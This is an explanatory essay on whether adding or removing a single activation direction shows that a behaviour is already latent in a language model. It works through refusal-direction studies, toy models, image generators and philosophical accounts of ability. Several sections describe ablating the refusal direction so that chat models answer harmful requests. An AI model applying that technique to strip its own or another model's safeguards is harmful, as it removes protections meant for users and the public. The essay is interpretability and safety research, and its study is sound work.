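# Single-direction activation interventions as a test of whether a behavior is already represented in a model

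## Activation directions, fine-tuning and the meaning of latent

A language model computes its answer through a long series of intermediate lists of numbers, called activations. Anyone with a copy of the model can change those numbers while it runs. A single-direction intervention, one of the simplest such changes, adds the same list of numbers to the activations for every input or removes one component from them. Researchers have used these interventions to make chat models refuse requests, stop refusing them, take on a persona or answer in another language. Some argue from these results that if such a small change brings out a behavior, the behavior must already have been in the model.

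Gemma 7B IT, a chat model from Google, lists three benefits of yoga for physical health when asked. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) gave the model the same harmless request while adding one vector to its activations, and it refused on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. The prompt and the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training) were the same both times.

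Whether refusing that question was already in the model depends on what "already in the model" means, which depends in turn on where the vector is applied and where it came from. In one sense the behavior plainly was there, since Gemma had been trained to refuse harmful requests and could already produce refusals. But nothing suggests that it would ever have refused this question without the vector.

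### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand long. That list then passes through a stack of layers, 28 of them in Gemma 7B. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and a small network called an MLP transforms each token's numbers separately. Neither part overwrites what came before. Each adds its output to the running total:

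activation after a layer = activation before it + attention output + MLP output

This running total is called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a communication channel shared by all the components. After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into a probability for every possible next token. The additive design makes steering (adding a fixed vector) possible. If a researcher adds a vector halfway through the layers, it enters the total just as a layer's output would, and every later layer computes with it.

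An activation of several thousand numbers is a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. A direction in that space is a vector r of length one, and the dot product r·x measures how far the activation x extends along it. Most steering work is based on the hope that a concept such as "this request is harmful" has its own direction. No operation in the residual stream singles out individual numbers, so such a direction can run at any angle and involve all of the activation's numbers.

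The linear representation hypothesis, that models represent features as directions, remains unproven. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version, in which models represent all their features this way, from a weak one, in which they represent only some this way. One counterexample to the strong version is that transformer models arrange the days of the week around a circle. The weak version is hard to refute, because failing to find a direction for one concept doesn't rule out directions for others. Results also depend heavily on how the researcher defines the concept. One team took a model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello and looked for a direction separating black discs from white. Their linear classifiers scored between 62 and 75%. When they looked instead for a direction separating "my disc" from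 "your disc", the score rose to 99%. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, which is about as much as the evidence supports.

### Adding a direction and removing one

Steering, or activation addition, uses the formula

x' = x + αv

where v is a vector of length one and α is the steering strength. Suppose activations had only two numbers, with x = (2, 1), v = (0.6, 0.8) and α = 5. The steered activation is (2 + 3, 1 + 4) = (5, 5). Its extent along v has gone from 2 to 7, and it would have gone up by 5 whatever x had been.

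Directional ablation removes whatever the activation already has along a direction r of length one:

x' = x − r(r·x)

With the same x and r = (0.6, 0.8), the dot product is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2r gives (0.8, −0.6), whose dot product with r is zero. Here the size of the change depends on how far the input activation extends along r, and an activation with no component along r is unchanged.

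The effect of a strength of 5 depends on the length of the activation. The activation in the example has a length of about 2.2, so the added vector is more than twice as long. The same vector would barely change an activation of length 100.

In the refusal experiments, Arditi and colleagues added their vector to every token at a single layer. They ablated the direction from every token at every layer, which keeps later layers from reintroducing it.

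### Where the vector comes from

They computed their vector with a method called difference of means. They ran each model on 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. If the two averages were (4, 5) and (1, 1), the difference would be (3, 4), which has length 5 and points along (0.6, 0.8), the vector from the worked example. The distance between the two averages gives a natural strength to use with that direction.

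The method also produces a candidate direction for every layer and every token position between the end of the instruction and the start of the answer, so one must be chosen. Arditi and colleagues tested the candidates on 32 more harmful and 32 more harmless instructions. They selected the direction whose removal most suppressed refusal, provided that adding it induced refusal and removing it hardly changed the model's output on harmless requests. They excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a vector might merely push the model toward the opening word of a refusal. For Gemma 7B, they chose the direction from layer 14 at the last token before the answer.

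This procedure builds the vector by contrasting two kinds of request, without any information about what a refusal looks like. Later layers produce the refusal. The procedure's success does not show that the direction is the model's entire representation of refusal. Barez and colleagues warn that other, unidentified structures could also matter.

A vector like this is called an extracted vector because it comes from the model's own activations, whereas a trained vector comes from gradient descent. To train one, the researcher collects examples of the wanted behavior and repeatedly adjusts the vector in small steps to make those answers more probable, without changing the model's weights. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, train one vector per layer this way and call the result a shift adapter. On nine behaviors and 18 models, their trained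 vectors scored 0.68 on average for adherence to the target behavior, against 0.17 for the best of three kinds of extracted vector. Trained vectors are clearly more effective, but they are harder to interpret because gradient descent has fitted them to examples of the right answers and could have put some of that content into them.

Fine-tuning changes the weights instead. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of them. LoRA, a very common method that needs fewer computing resources, freezes each weight matrix W and trains two smaller matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. B and A share a small inner dimension called the rank. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix contains almost 17 million numbers, while a LoRA of rank 8 trains about 65,000 for it.

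LoRA and steering differ in kind as well as in size. LoRA multiplies the incoming activation z by BA, so what it adds can vary with the input, whereas a steering vector is the same for a question about yoga and a question about tax law. If the steered model responds to those two questions in different and sensible ways, the frozen weights must be producing the difference. This is the main reason people treat steering as evidence about what a model already holds. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026), which compares steering with other ways of adapting a model, notes that it is also easy to undo. Removing the vector restores the original model, whereas fine-tuning is hard to reverse.

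### Three things latent can mean

People who call a behavior latent in a model may mean that a concept can be read from its activations, that the model can produce the behavior, or that it would produce the behavior after a small intervention. Evidence for one of these claims is often treated as evidence for another.

Researchers usually read a concept from a model by training a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input. A good probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe that reads whether a statement is true from Gemma-2-9B-Instruct's activations, and split those activations into thousands of component features. Of the 100 features most aligned with the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's true-or-false answer was most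 sensitive. Removing features that were in both groups flipped between 13 and 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features in only the probe-aligned group and 1% for random features.

A probe may even identify a correct answer that the model does not generate in many attempts. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) sampled 1,000 answers from each of three models to each of about 1,700 factual questions. On 9% of the questions, a probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one although the model had not generated it once. The researchers had to add the correct answer by hand to the list the probe ranked, so the result is closer to recognition than to recall.

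The phrase "can produce" is also unclear. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, criticize evaluators for measuring what models are able to do without asking what "able" means. Read literally, the word covers nearly everything, because a language model gives some tiny probability to almost any string of tokens. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, therefore propose "accessible support", meaning the behaviors a model can practically produce within a finite budget. A claim that a model can do something is incomplete without a number of tries, because some behaviors appear on an ordinary try, some appear only among many samples, and some require a chain of unlikely steps that sampling will not reliably complete.

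Defining a latent behavior as one that a small push can produce depends on what counts as small. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measures the push as the length of the shortest program that gets a model to a given level of performance. For mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following, a few kilobytes can be enough. After pretraining alone, strong performance may still take megabytes or gigabytes, and post-training (the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant) reduces this to less than one kilobyte. A steering vector of 3,000 numbers at two bytes each takes up 6 kilobytes, which is small by this measure but not zero. Stored size is also different from how far the vector moves the activations, so a vector can be small by one measure and large by the other.

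*The Master Key Hypothesis* (Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) counts a capability as latent if steering or prompting can elicit it and as absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. This definition doesn't clearly classify a capability elicited by a trained vector, because adding the vector is a form of steering but the vector itself is a product of training.

The three meanings of "latent" lead to different conclusions about the yoga question. Something like harmfulness can be read from Gemma's activations, since otherwise the difference of means would have found nothing useful. The model can also write refusals. But only adding the direction has been shown to make it refuse a question about yoga.

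### Elicitation and teaching

Elicitation brings out what a model already holds, and teaching puts in what it lacks. The difference matters first for judging what post-training did. Much of it rewards good responses while penalizing the model for straying from its starting point. In that setup, Li and Liu show, the ideal result gives each response a probability proportional to

p₀ · exp(R/β)

where p₀ is its probability before training, R its reward and β the weight of the penalty. A response that starts out a thousand times rarer than its rival draws level once its reward is higher by β times the logarithm of 1,000, or about 6.9β. A little beyond that point it dominates. On a benchmark this can look like a new ability, even though the model could produce the response all along. The reverse also happens. Plain imitation of examples can carry in something new when the examples come from a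 stronger model or from a long search. Neither the size of the gain nor the name of the training method settles which of the two took place.

The difference between a latent capability and a missing one also matters for judging what a model could be made to do. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a latent capability may need only minimal data and computing power to surface, which puts it within reach of people with few resources. Teaching a missing capability takes more information, and the amount is easier to predict. Before any training, however, an evaluator who looks only at answers may see two models fail every question on a dangerous topic and give them the same score, even though one needs only a handful of examples to start answering and the other would have to be taught the whole subject.

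## The definition and the argument for it

Before any training, steering might tell apart two models that fail the same questions. Gröger and colleagues supply the core of a test. They count a capacity as already in the model when one constant vector brings it out on inputs that the vector's training never included, and as memorized when the gain appears only on the training items. To decide a single case, that criterion needs several more conditions:

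*A behavior is latent in a given model if some vector, added at a stated site and within a stated strength, produces it on held-out inputs to a stated score, while control vectors of equal length do not and the model's other abilities survive.*

### What goes wrong without each clause

In the definition, "a given model" means one set of weights. Harding and Sharadin count a model before and after fine-tuning as two models, because fine-tuning differs only in degree from training a new model that starts from old weights. A vector that brings out a behavior in a chat model therefore does not show that the base model had the behavior, since post-training may have added it.

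The word "some" matters because methods of finding vectors vary widely in quality. If the definition named one method, such as the difference of means, some behaviors would count as absent even though a trained vector easily brings them out. Because the definition allows any vector, a single one that works is enough to meet it, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists, however many are tried.

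A site is the set of layers and token positions where the vector is added. A later site leaves less of the model to process the steered activation. In a 28-layer model with 3,000-dimensional activations, using a separate vector at each layer instead of a single vector raises the number of freely chosen values from 3,000 to 84,000. A loose claim about "a vector" could describe either intervention.

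Without a limit on its strength, the added vector can overwhelm the information from the prompt. If the activations have length 100 and the vector has length 10,000, all the steered activations point within about 1.2 degrees of each other, whatever the prompt. Transformer layers usually rescale their input before using it, so the later layers receive almost the same input for every prompt. A vector that is too weak has no effect, and the usable range can be narrow. The vectors trained by Gröger and colleagues kept at least 90% of their effect only between 0.80 and 1.34 times their trained length.

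Testing a vector on held-out inputs guards against memorization. Harding and Sharadin imagine a man, Kevin, who sorts Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake because he has already seen every vase along with its label. His record is no evidence that he can detect a forgery. Similarly, a vector trained and tested on the same 50 questions could score well only because it was fitted to those questions.

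The definition requires a stated score so that lucky guesses don't count as ability. Another of their examples is a model that picks every token uniformly at random from the whole vocabulary. It could produce any correct answer, but hardly anyone would credit it with any ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) calls a task reliably solvable when a model's chance of success is at least a probability δ, which separates stable capability from lucky guesses. Balasubramanian and colleagues also require the performance to hold up under small changes in the wording of the question and the prompt. The unsteered model has to fall short of the stated score, because otherwise the ability isn't latent.

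The test needs other vectors as controls because some behaviors appear whenever anything disturbs the model. A large change to the activations in any direction may make the model ramble or drop an instruction, and a researcher who tries only one direction could mistake this fragility for a hidden trait. Researchers also need to try as many control vectors as they tried candidates for the vector under test. Gröger and colleagues repeated an experiment that samples 300 random changes to a model's weights, keeps the 20 that score best on one set of grade-school math problems, and tests those 20 on new problems. In 12 of 18 models, some of the 20 still beat the original model. That experiment changed weights, but someone who tries enough random activation vectors might well find a good one too.

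The last clause, which requires that other abilities survive, can apply only to abilities compatible with the behavior. A model steered into French will fail a test of English prose without violating the clause, but it should still be able to do arithmetic in French. If nobody tests other abilities, a vector that leaves the model unable to write a second sentence will score very well on brevity.

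### The constant-vector argument

These clauses make a positive result harder to get by accident. What makes it evidence about the model at all is that the vector is the same for every input, as Gröger and colleagues argue for their trained vectors. Write h(x) for the activation that the early layers compute from input x, and F for everything the later layers do. The steered output is

F(h(x) + v)

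F and v are the same for any two inputs, so only h(x) differs, and the frozen early layers compute h(x). Any difference between the two steered answers therefore comes from the frozen model.

Although the vector is constant, its effect is not. For a small vector, calculus gives the approximation

F(h(x) + v) ≈ F(h(x)) + J(x)v

where J(x), the Jacobian of the later layers at that input, is a table of how much each output number changes per unit of change in each activation number. The whole effect of steering is J(x) times v. The researcher chose v, but J(x) comes from the frozen weights and can be different for every input. For a simple case, let the later layers multiply two numbers, a and b, and let the vector raise b by 1. The output then changes by a. An input with a = 3 goes up by 3 and an input with a = −2 goes down by 2, from the identical push. If the later layers only added and scaled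 their inputs, J would be the same everywhere and steering would shift every answer by the same amount.

The argument applies only to the differences between steered answers. Whatever those answers have in common may come from the vector. The vector could also supply specific content, such as the entries of a lookup table, while the frozen model selects the right entry for each input. And the frozen model computes the differences when the vector is present, but it may not compute them when the vector is absent.

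### Two models that always output zero

A toy case shows what the test can detect that ordinary questioning can't. ReLU is a function common in neural networks that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Model A computes

ReLU(f(x) − 10 + g)

where f(x) is some useful quantity between 0 and 5, and g is an internal number that is always 0 in normal use. The sum inside the brackets never rises above −5, so model A outputs 0 for every input. Model B has the same form without f, so it computes ReLU(g − 10) and also outputs 0 for every input. No set of questions, however long, separates the two. Adding to g does:

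| Added to g | Model A, f(x) = 1 | Model A, f(x) = 3 | Model A, f(x) = 5 | Model B, any input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| 15 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 5 |

When the addition is 10, model A outputs f(x) exactly. Model B's output doesn't depend on x for any addition, because no part of model B computes anything from x. Getting model B to output f(x) would require training it to compute f.

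In the last row, model B outputs 5 at 15, so a scoring rule that rewards any output above zero would pass it. The score therefore has to measure whether the output follows f(x), the part that only the frozen model can supply.

Model A also shows a limit of the Jacobian formula. At g = 0, a slight increase in g changes nothing for any input, so the derivative is zero and the formula predicts that steering will have no effect. The exact version averages the Jacobian along the path from the unsteered activation to the steered one. For f(x) = 3, the derivative is 0 until g reaches 7 and 1 for the remaining 3 of the 10 units. The average is 0.3, and multiplying it by 10 gives the correct answer, 3. For f(x) = 5, the unit switches on halfway, so the average is 0.5 and the effect is 5. Adding the same constant to g therefore produces an output that varies with x, because the point where the unit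 switches on depends on the input.

Gradient descent relies on the same derivative. At g = 0 the derivative is zero, so gradient descent starting there would never change g. A researcher training a vector on model A would therefore fail and might conclude that A is like B. Real models have thousands of numbers that can be changed, and the derivative is unlikely to be exactly zero for all of them, but the example shows how a sound search method can miss a behavior that a single addition would elicit.

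### A vector that forces one word

The definition as it stands also lets in a trivial case. After the last layer, the model gives every word in its vocabulary a score, which is the dot product of the final activation h with a list of numbers u that belongs to the word. (The model first rescales the activation, but that leaves the ranking of the words unchanged.) Adding αv after the last layer changes a word's score from u·h to

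u·h + α(u·v)

We can choose v so that each unit of strength raises the score of "banana" by, say, at least 2 points more than that of any other word. If no word ever leads "banana" by more than 30 points before v is added, any strength above 15 puts "banana" first on every prompt, and the model writes it repeatedly.

The behavior "always say banana" now meets nearly every condition in the definition. The vector produces it on every held-out input. Random vectors of equal length don't, though some may force a different word. A model that only says "banana" can't show any other abilities, so there are none to check. Only the site and the strength limit could exclude this behavior, but researchers only have to state them under the definition, which doesn't specify what they must be. Ruling out the last few layers, as Arditi and colleagues did for refusal, helps but doesn't fully solve the problem,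 because a vector added earlier stays in the residual stream through the last layer unless later layers cancel it.

The constant-vector argument doesn't apply here because the answers don't differ, so there are no differences for the frozen model to have computed. Harding and Sharadin discuss a similar case, in which a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for 23 + 34. The model gives the right answer without adding the numbers. They propose two checks. The output should change when a relevant part of the question changes, such as 24 in place of 23, and it should stay the same when an irrelevant part changes, such as "plus" in place of the plus sign. The 57 model fails the first check. We can't run that check on a model that always says "banana", because no part of any question is relevant to what it should say.

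The definition therefore needs one more condition. The behavior must call for different outputs on different inputs, and the score must measure whether those differences are correct. Many behaviors partly meet this condition. When Gemma refused to list the benefits of yoga, the vector accounted for the refusal, since Gemma refuses almost any request with that vector applied. But the reason it gave was about yoga, so that part of the output depended on the question.

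### Hidden capabilities in small image generators

In the toy case, f was in model A by construction. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) looked for something similar in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, using networks they had trained themselves on data whose contents they knew exactly. They used a small diffusion model, a type of image generator that starts from noise and removes it step by step. It drew circles in images of 32 by 32 pixels, from prompts made up of numbers for color and size. The researchers trained it on large red, large blue and small red circles, with 2,048 images of each, and tested whether it could draw a small blue circle, which was not in the training data. Separately trained classifiers judged the color and size of the results.

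The researchers ran the training five times and tested saved copies of the model along the way. With ordinary prompts, the model drew small blue circles with nearly 100% accuracy after about 8,000 training steps in some runs, but never succeeded in others. The researchers then strengthened the "blue" component of the model's internal encoding of the prompt and weakened the "large" one. With this intervention, the model succeeded in all five runs from about 6,000 steps on. Prompts with exaggerated color values, bluer than any in training, also worked from about that point, and none of the methods worked earlier.

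That last result serves largely as a control. If the intervention itself had made the circle blue and small, it should have worked on earlier copies of the model too. A further experiment supported the same conclusion, using runs where ordinary prompts did eventually work. The researchers put the finished model's prompt encoder into earlier copies, and ordinary prompts then succeeded at roughly the stage where the interventions had. The part of the model that draws the image had therefore learned what it needed before the part that encodes the prompt.

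Park and colleagues found a longer delay with photographs of celebrities, where the unseen combination was a woman wearing a hat. Interventions began to produce it at around 500,000 training steps, but ordinary prompts still failed to do so after 2 million.

The method is similar to the one in the definition, but it uses two directions, and the amount it adds isn't strictly constant because the amount along "blue" depends on how far the encoded prompt already points that way. The researchers also tried four strengths for each direction, which makes 16 combinations, whereas an ordinary prompt gets one try. The extra tries can't explain why success began at the same stage in all five runs. The experiment establishes that a network can have a skill that its normal prompts don't bring out. The skill was modest, a new combination of a color and a size that the model had already drawn separately,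 and a language model's behaviors are seldom so easy to separate into parts.

### Learning a skill and having one

At 1,000 steps, the image model was able to learn to draw small blue circles but hadn't yet done so. By 6,000 steps it had learned to draw them but wasn't doing it. People say the model "has the potential" in both cases, but Aristotle distinguished them in *On the Soul*. He describes three ways of being a knower. A person may be a knower because human beings can acquire knowledge, because he has learned grammar and can use it whenever he wants if nothing external prevents him, or because he is using his knowledge now. Moving from the first stage to the second takes instruction, which changes the person repeatedly. Moving from the second to the third is a different kind of transition, and Aristotle thinks it is wrong even to call it an alteration, just as a builder is not altered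 when he builds. He adds that the first two stages, which are both kinds of potentiality, have no separate names.

The definition needs the second stage, in which a thing has a capacity without exercising it. A network with random weights is a potential French speaker in the first-stage sense, since enough training would make it one, so including that stage would make nearly everything latent. Gröger and colleagues, who borrow Aristotle's terms, also define potentiality in the second-stage sense.

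Aristotle's grammarian can start using his knowledge by himself, but model A can't, because no input changes g and someone has to change it from outside. Aristotle does allow for an external hindrance, and removing a direction from a model's activations looks much like removing such a hindrance. Adding a vector looks more like supplying something the model lacked. In model A, however, adding 10 to g fits both descriptions equally well, since it supplies a value the model couldn't produce and also cancels the −10 that was suppressing f(x). Whether an intervention adds or subtracts is therefore a poor guide to whether it teaches the model a behavior or releases one the model already had.

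### Testing the definition against accounts of ability

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes a family of philosophical theories in which someone is able to do a thing if they do it in some possible situation that meets a condition C. The steering definition has this form, where C is that the model is unchanged except for one added vector of limited length at a known site. Whether such a theory works depends on the choice of C, which has to be specifiable independently of the ability in question. For steering, this means fixing the site and the maximum strength before the experiment, because raising the limit until the behavior appears would guarantee a positive result.

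An older theory holds that a person is able to do whatever they would do if they tried. The philosopher Keith Lehrer objected with the case of someone who has a pathological aversion to red candy because it looks like drops of blood. He would take a piece if he chose to, but he is unable to choose to. A model may be in a comparable position when no prompt brings out a behavior but a steering vector does. The behavior is latent by the steering definition, but the model may still be unable to do it by the ordinary standard that Lehrer appeals to. Calling a behavior latent is therefore a weaker claim than saying the model is able to do it, and a person without access to the model's activations may never see the behavior.

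Harding and Sharadin adapt the older theory to machine learning. In their account, a model has a capability if, under some background conditions, such as a choice of prompt, it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". Trying means only that the task best explains the output, which the two checks on changed questions are meant to establish. Harding and Sharadin say any account of capability must require reliable success, separate having a capability from displaying it, and rule out success by coincidence. The steering definition meets the first requirement through the score and the held-out inputs, and it also meets the second. As the "banana" example shows, it meets the third only with the extra condition about differing outputs.

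The two accounts treat failures differently. Harding and Sharadin discard outputs where the model wasn't trying. They argue that training on human feedback mostly leaves a model's harmful capabilities intact and makes it less likely to try to use them. Under the steering definition, every failure counts against the vector, whether or not the model was trying. A vector that raises a score from 10% to 80% may have made the model attempt a task it was already good at, or made it better at a task it was already attempting. Only the first is a clear case of an ability the model had but wasn't using, and the score alone can't distinguish the two.

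The hardest case for any definition of this type is a test that creates what it is testing for. *Finkish Dispositions* (Lewis, 1997) discusses a machine that makes a dead wire live as soon as a conductor touches it. Anyone who tests the wire by touching it with a conductor will find current, even though the wire was dead before the test. Lewis therefore requires the object to have some property before the test and keep it throughout, and this property must be all the object needs to contribute to cause the response once the test begins. If the test supplies part of that contribution, the object did not already have the disposition.

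When the repair is applied to steering, its result depends on whether the vector counts as part of the test or part of the model. If it is part of the test, like a prompt, the unchanged weights are all the model needs, so everything steering can produce was already there, including "banana". If it is part of the model, none of those behaviors was there beforehand. Adding a constant at a layer is the same arithmetic as giving that layer extra trained parameters, and without them even model A outputs zero. Harding and Sharadin face a version of this problem with fine-tuning, which on their view creates a new model. Their moderate answer, which also suits steering, is that if very little computing power is enough to bring out a behavior, that is indirect evidence that the original model had the ability.

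Lewis's repair suggests an experiment to look for the property that was there before. A researcher can disable parts of the frozen model while applying the vector and see whether the behavior stops. In model A, disabling f makes the output zero for every input. In the "banana" case, a researcher could disable almost any layer and the model would still output "banana".

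## What one direction does to refusal

Arditi and colleagues switched refusal on and off in 13 open chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters, including Gemma 7B. They computed a separate difference-of-means vector for each model, then added it on 100 new harmless requests and removed its direction on 100 new harmful ones. They counted a response as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". In all 13 models, adding the vector produced refusals of harmless requests, and removing the direction sharply reduced refusals of harmful ones.

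The experiment meets most of the definition's conditions, since it used held-out requests, a fixed layer and a strength taken from the data. Later work added random directions as controls. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), which compares refusals on safety grounds with refusals for lack of knowledge, random directions did not raise refusal as the extracted directions did.

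Steered refusal only partly meets the condition about differing outputs. Safety training aims to make a model refuse harmful requests and answer the rest. A vector that makes the model refuse a question about yoga produces refusal, but not the ability to refuse selectively.

### Adding the direction and removing it

The added vector is the average activation for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones, so adding it moves the average harmless request to where the average harmful request lies at that layer. If harmful requests average 8 along the direction and harmless ones average 2, the vector adds 6, and a typical harmless request ends up at 8. The later layers then produce a refusal. This shows that adding the vector can make the model refuse requests it normally wouldn't. It doesn't show how the model refuses harmful requests, which might involve a different mechanism.

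When Arditi and colleagues removed the direction, most refusals of harmful requests disappeared, so the models' ordinary refusals depended on it. A model that produces gibberish has also stopped refusing, so they had a separate classifier judge whether the new responses were unsafe. Many were, which means the models had kept the ability to answer harmful requests through safety training.

The constant-vector argument doesn't cover removal, because the amount removed varies with the input. But after removal, every activation is zero along the direction, so that component carries no information about the request. The content of 100 different answers must therefore come from the frozen weights and the rest of the activation. The researcher still imposes the value zero, which in the example is below the harmless average of 2, so removing the direction does more than make harmful requests look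 harmless.

In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave two chat models questions on hazardous subjects, both in open form and with four answers to choose from. Without any intervention, the models almost never refused the multiple-choice version, and on that version they were about as accurate on questions they usually refused in open form as on ones they never refused. Removing the refusal direction left their choices essentially unchanged, which suggests that the direction carries a signal to refuse and none of the knowledge. Picking a letter is easier than writing an answer, so the experiment is better evidence that the knowledge survives than that the full ability does.

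Removing the refusal direction mostly leaves other abilities intact. The one known exception is performance on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) tested seven chat models on it and found that removing the extracted direction lowered scores by 3 to 8 points. They also used gradient descent to find a direction that controls refusal, and removing that one lowered scores by about 40% less on average. Some of the loss therefore came from other information in the extracted vector, not from the loss of refusal itself.

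### Harmfulness and refusal

The harmful instructions differ from the harmless ones both in their subject and in the model being about to refuse them. A difference of means can't separate these two differences. Arditi and colleagues call their vector a refusal direction because of its effect on the model's behavior, and acknowledge that it may represent harm, danger, or nothing that is easy to name.

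One remedy is to compare harmful requests with each other. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a method for steering models from flat refusals toward safe alternatives, subtracts the average activation for harmful requests the model answered from the average for those it refused. This cancels much of the harmful subject matter. Some may remain, because the requests a model answers are probably milder or less obvious than the ones it refuses.

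Harmfulness and refusal also seem to appear at different places in the prompt. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) reports that Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a harmfulness direction at the instruction and a separate refusal direction at the tokens that follow it, and showed that one can be present without the other. *Minionese* found such a gap in some languages with less training data, where a probe could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones but the models often failed to refuse the harmful ones.

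The yoga example can therefore be interpreted in two ways. If the vector represents harmfulness, adding it makes the model process a harmless request as harmful, and the model's existing link between harm and refusal should then produce a refusal that calls yoga dangerous. If the vector represents refusal, adding it makes the model begin to decline and then generate a reason. Arditi and colleagues took Gemma's vector from the last token before the answer, which is on the refusal side of the division that Zhao and colleagues propose. The vector could still represent harmfulness, because attention can carry information about harm forward to that token.

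### Refusal before chat training

All 13 models had gone through chat training, which may have added the refusals. Arditi and colleagues also examined four base models, which had only been pretrained, and found the chat models' direction already expressed in their activations. This shows that a researcher can read the direction from a base model, but not that the model uses it to refuse.

In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three base models, which refused 48% of them on average, compared with 90% for the chat versions. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests. Adding the refusal direction raised the base models' refusals of harmful requests above 88%. Vectors from the base model and from its chat version both worked. Adding the direction also made base models refuse harmless requests. In two of the three base models, Gemma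 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, removing the direction nearly eliminated refusal.

Both models were released after ChatGPT, however, so their pretraining text may include its refusals. Readers of the post pointed out that Google had filtered unsafe text from Gemma 2's pretraining data, and that the data for Qwen's next version included worked examples of instructions. Models like these learn some of what chat training teaches before that training starts.

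The third model, LLaMA 1 7B, was trained on web text collected before ChatGPT existed. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, though its refusals were often short and blunt. Steering it with its own vector often produced claims that it didn't understand the request or couldn't do it. Removing the direction didn't work on this model. In the discussion under the post, one participant found that Pythia 12B, an older model pretrained on a public dataset, refused 13% of harmful requests. With a prompt that introduced a helpful and polite assistant, it refused all of them, though many of those refusals were also claims of incompetence. Another participant suggested that a base model predicts what the speaker would say, and would predict fewer scruples from a henchman than from an assistant, which would make refusal depend on the speaker's role in the text.

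In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared three versions of Llama-3.1-8B: the base model, Meta's chat model (Instruct), and Tulu, which another team fine-tuned from the same base on example conversations. They extracted a direction from each version and also tried the base model's direction on the other two. Each number is the share of requests the model refused.

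| Version | Harmful, no change | Harmful, own direction removed | Harmless, no change | Harmless, own direction added | Harmless, base direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 21% | 17% | 1% | 59% | 59% |
| Tulu | 99% | 79% | 1% | 100% | 85% |
| Instruct | 98% | 1% | 0% | 100% | 8% |

Success with addition doesn't predict success with removal. Tulu refuses every harmless request when the researchers add its direction, but it still refuses 79% of harmful requests when they remove it. Testing only addition would have made Tulu and Instruct look the same, even though refusal depends almost completely on the direction in Instruct and only slightly on it in Tulu.

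The last column shows that chat training can change which vectors work. The base model's direction induces refusal in the base model and in Tulu, but barely does so in Instruct. Du and colleagues also extracted a direction that separates true statements from false ones. The base model's truth direction steered Instruct about as well as Instruct's own, so the refusal result doesn't reflect a general problem with moving vectors between models. The paper concludes that post-training changes the refusal direction and leaves the truth direction largely unchanged, though the 85% for Tulu is an exception to the claim about refusal.

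Du and colleagues also found poor transfer from base to chat in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the two models in which Kissane and colleagues had found good transfer from chat to base. The findings are compatible if a base model responds to several vectors and chat training makes the model depend on only some of them. But they count against the simple explanation that chat training only strengthens one existing direction.

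Whether refusal is latent in these base models depends on the kind of request. They already refuse harmful requests by default, from about a fifth of the time to about half, so that behavior isn't latent. It became reliable with chat training. Refusing harmless requests is latent, and steering brings it out. Steering with Llama-3.1-8B's own base vector produced refusals on only 59% of harmless requests, and removing that vector hardly affected the model's ordinary refusals, so there is little sign that the base model depends on one direction as the Instruct version later does.

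### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to harm, such as when a question leaves out necessary information, asks for something the model can't do, or treats the model as if it had a body. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, extracted a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal in three chat models. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions had a cosine of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, and several pairs were close to 0. Two random directions in a space that size typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of 0. The 11 directions are therefore distinct but mostly related. Those for the safety categories are more similar to each other than to the rest.

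To compare the directions, the researchers assembled 200 prompts, half of which the model should refuse, and chose them so that the unsteered model handled exactly half of each group correctly. Steering Gemma along the hate-speech direction made it refuse every prompt, and steering along the direction for incomplete requests made it refuse 92% of the prompts it should refuse and 94% of those it should answer. Steering made the models refuse more often without improving how well they distinguished the two groups. Accuracy stayed near 50% for every direction in all three models, because the gains on prompts they should refuse canceled the losses on prompts they should answer.

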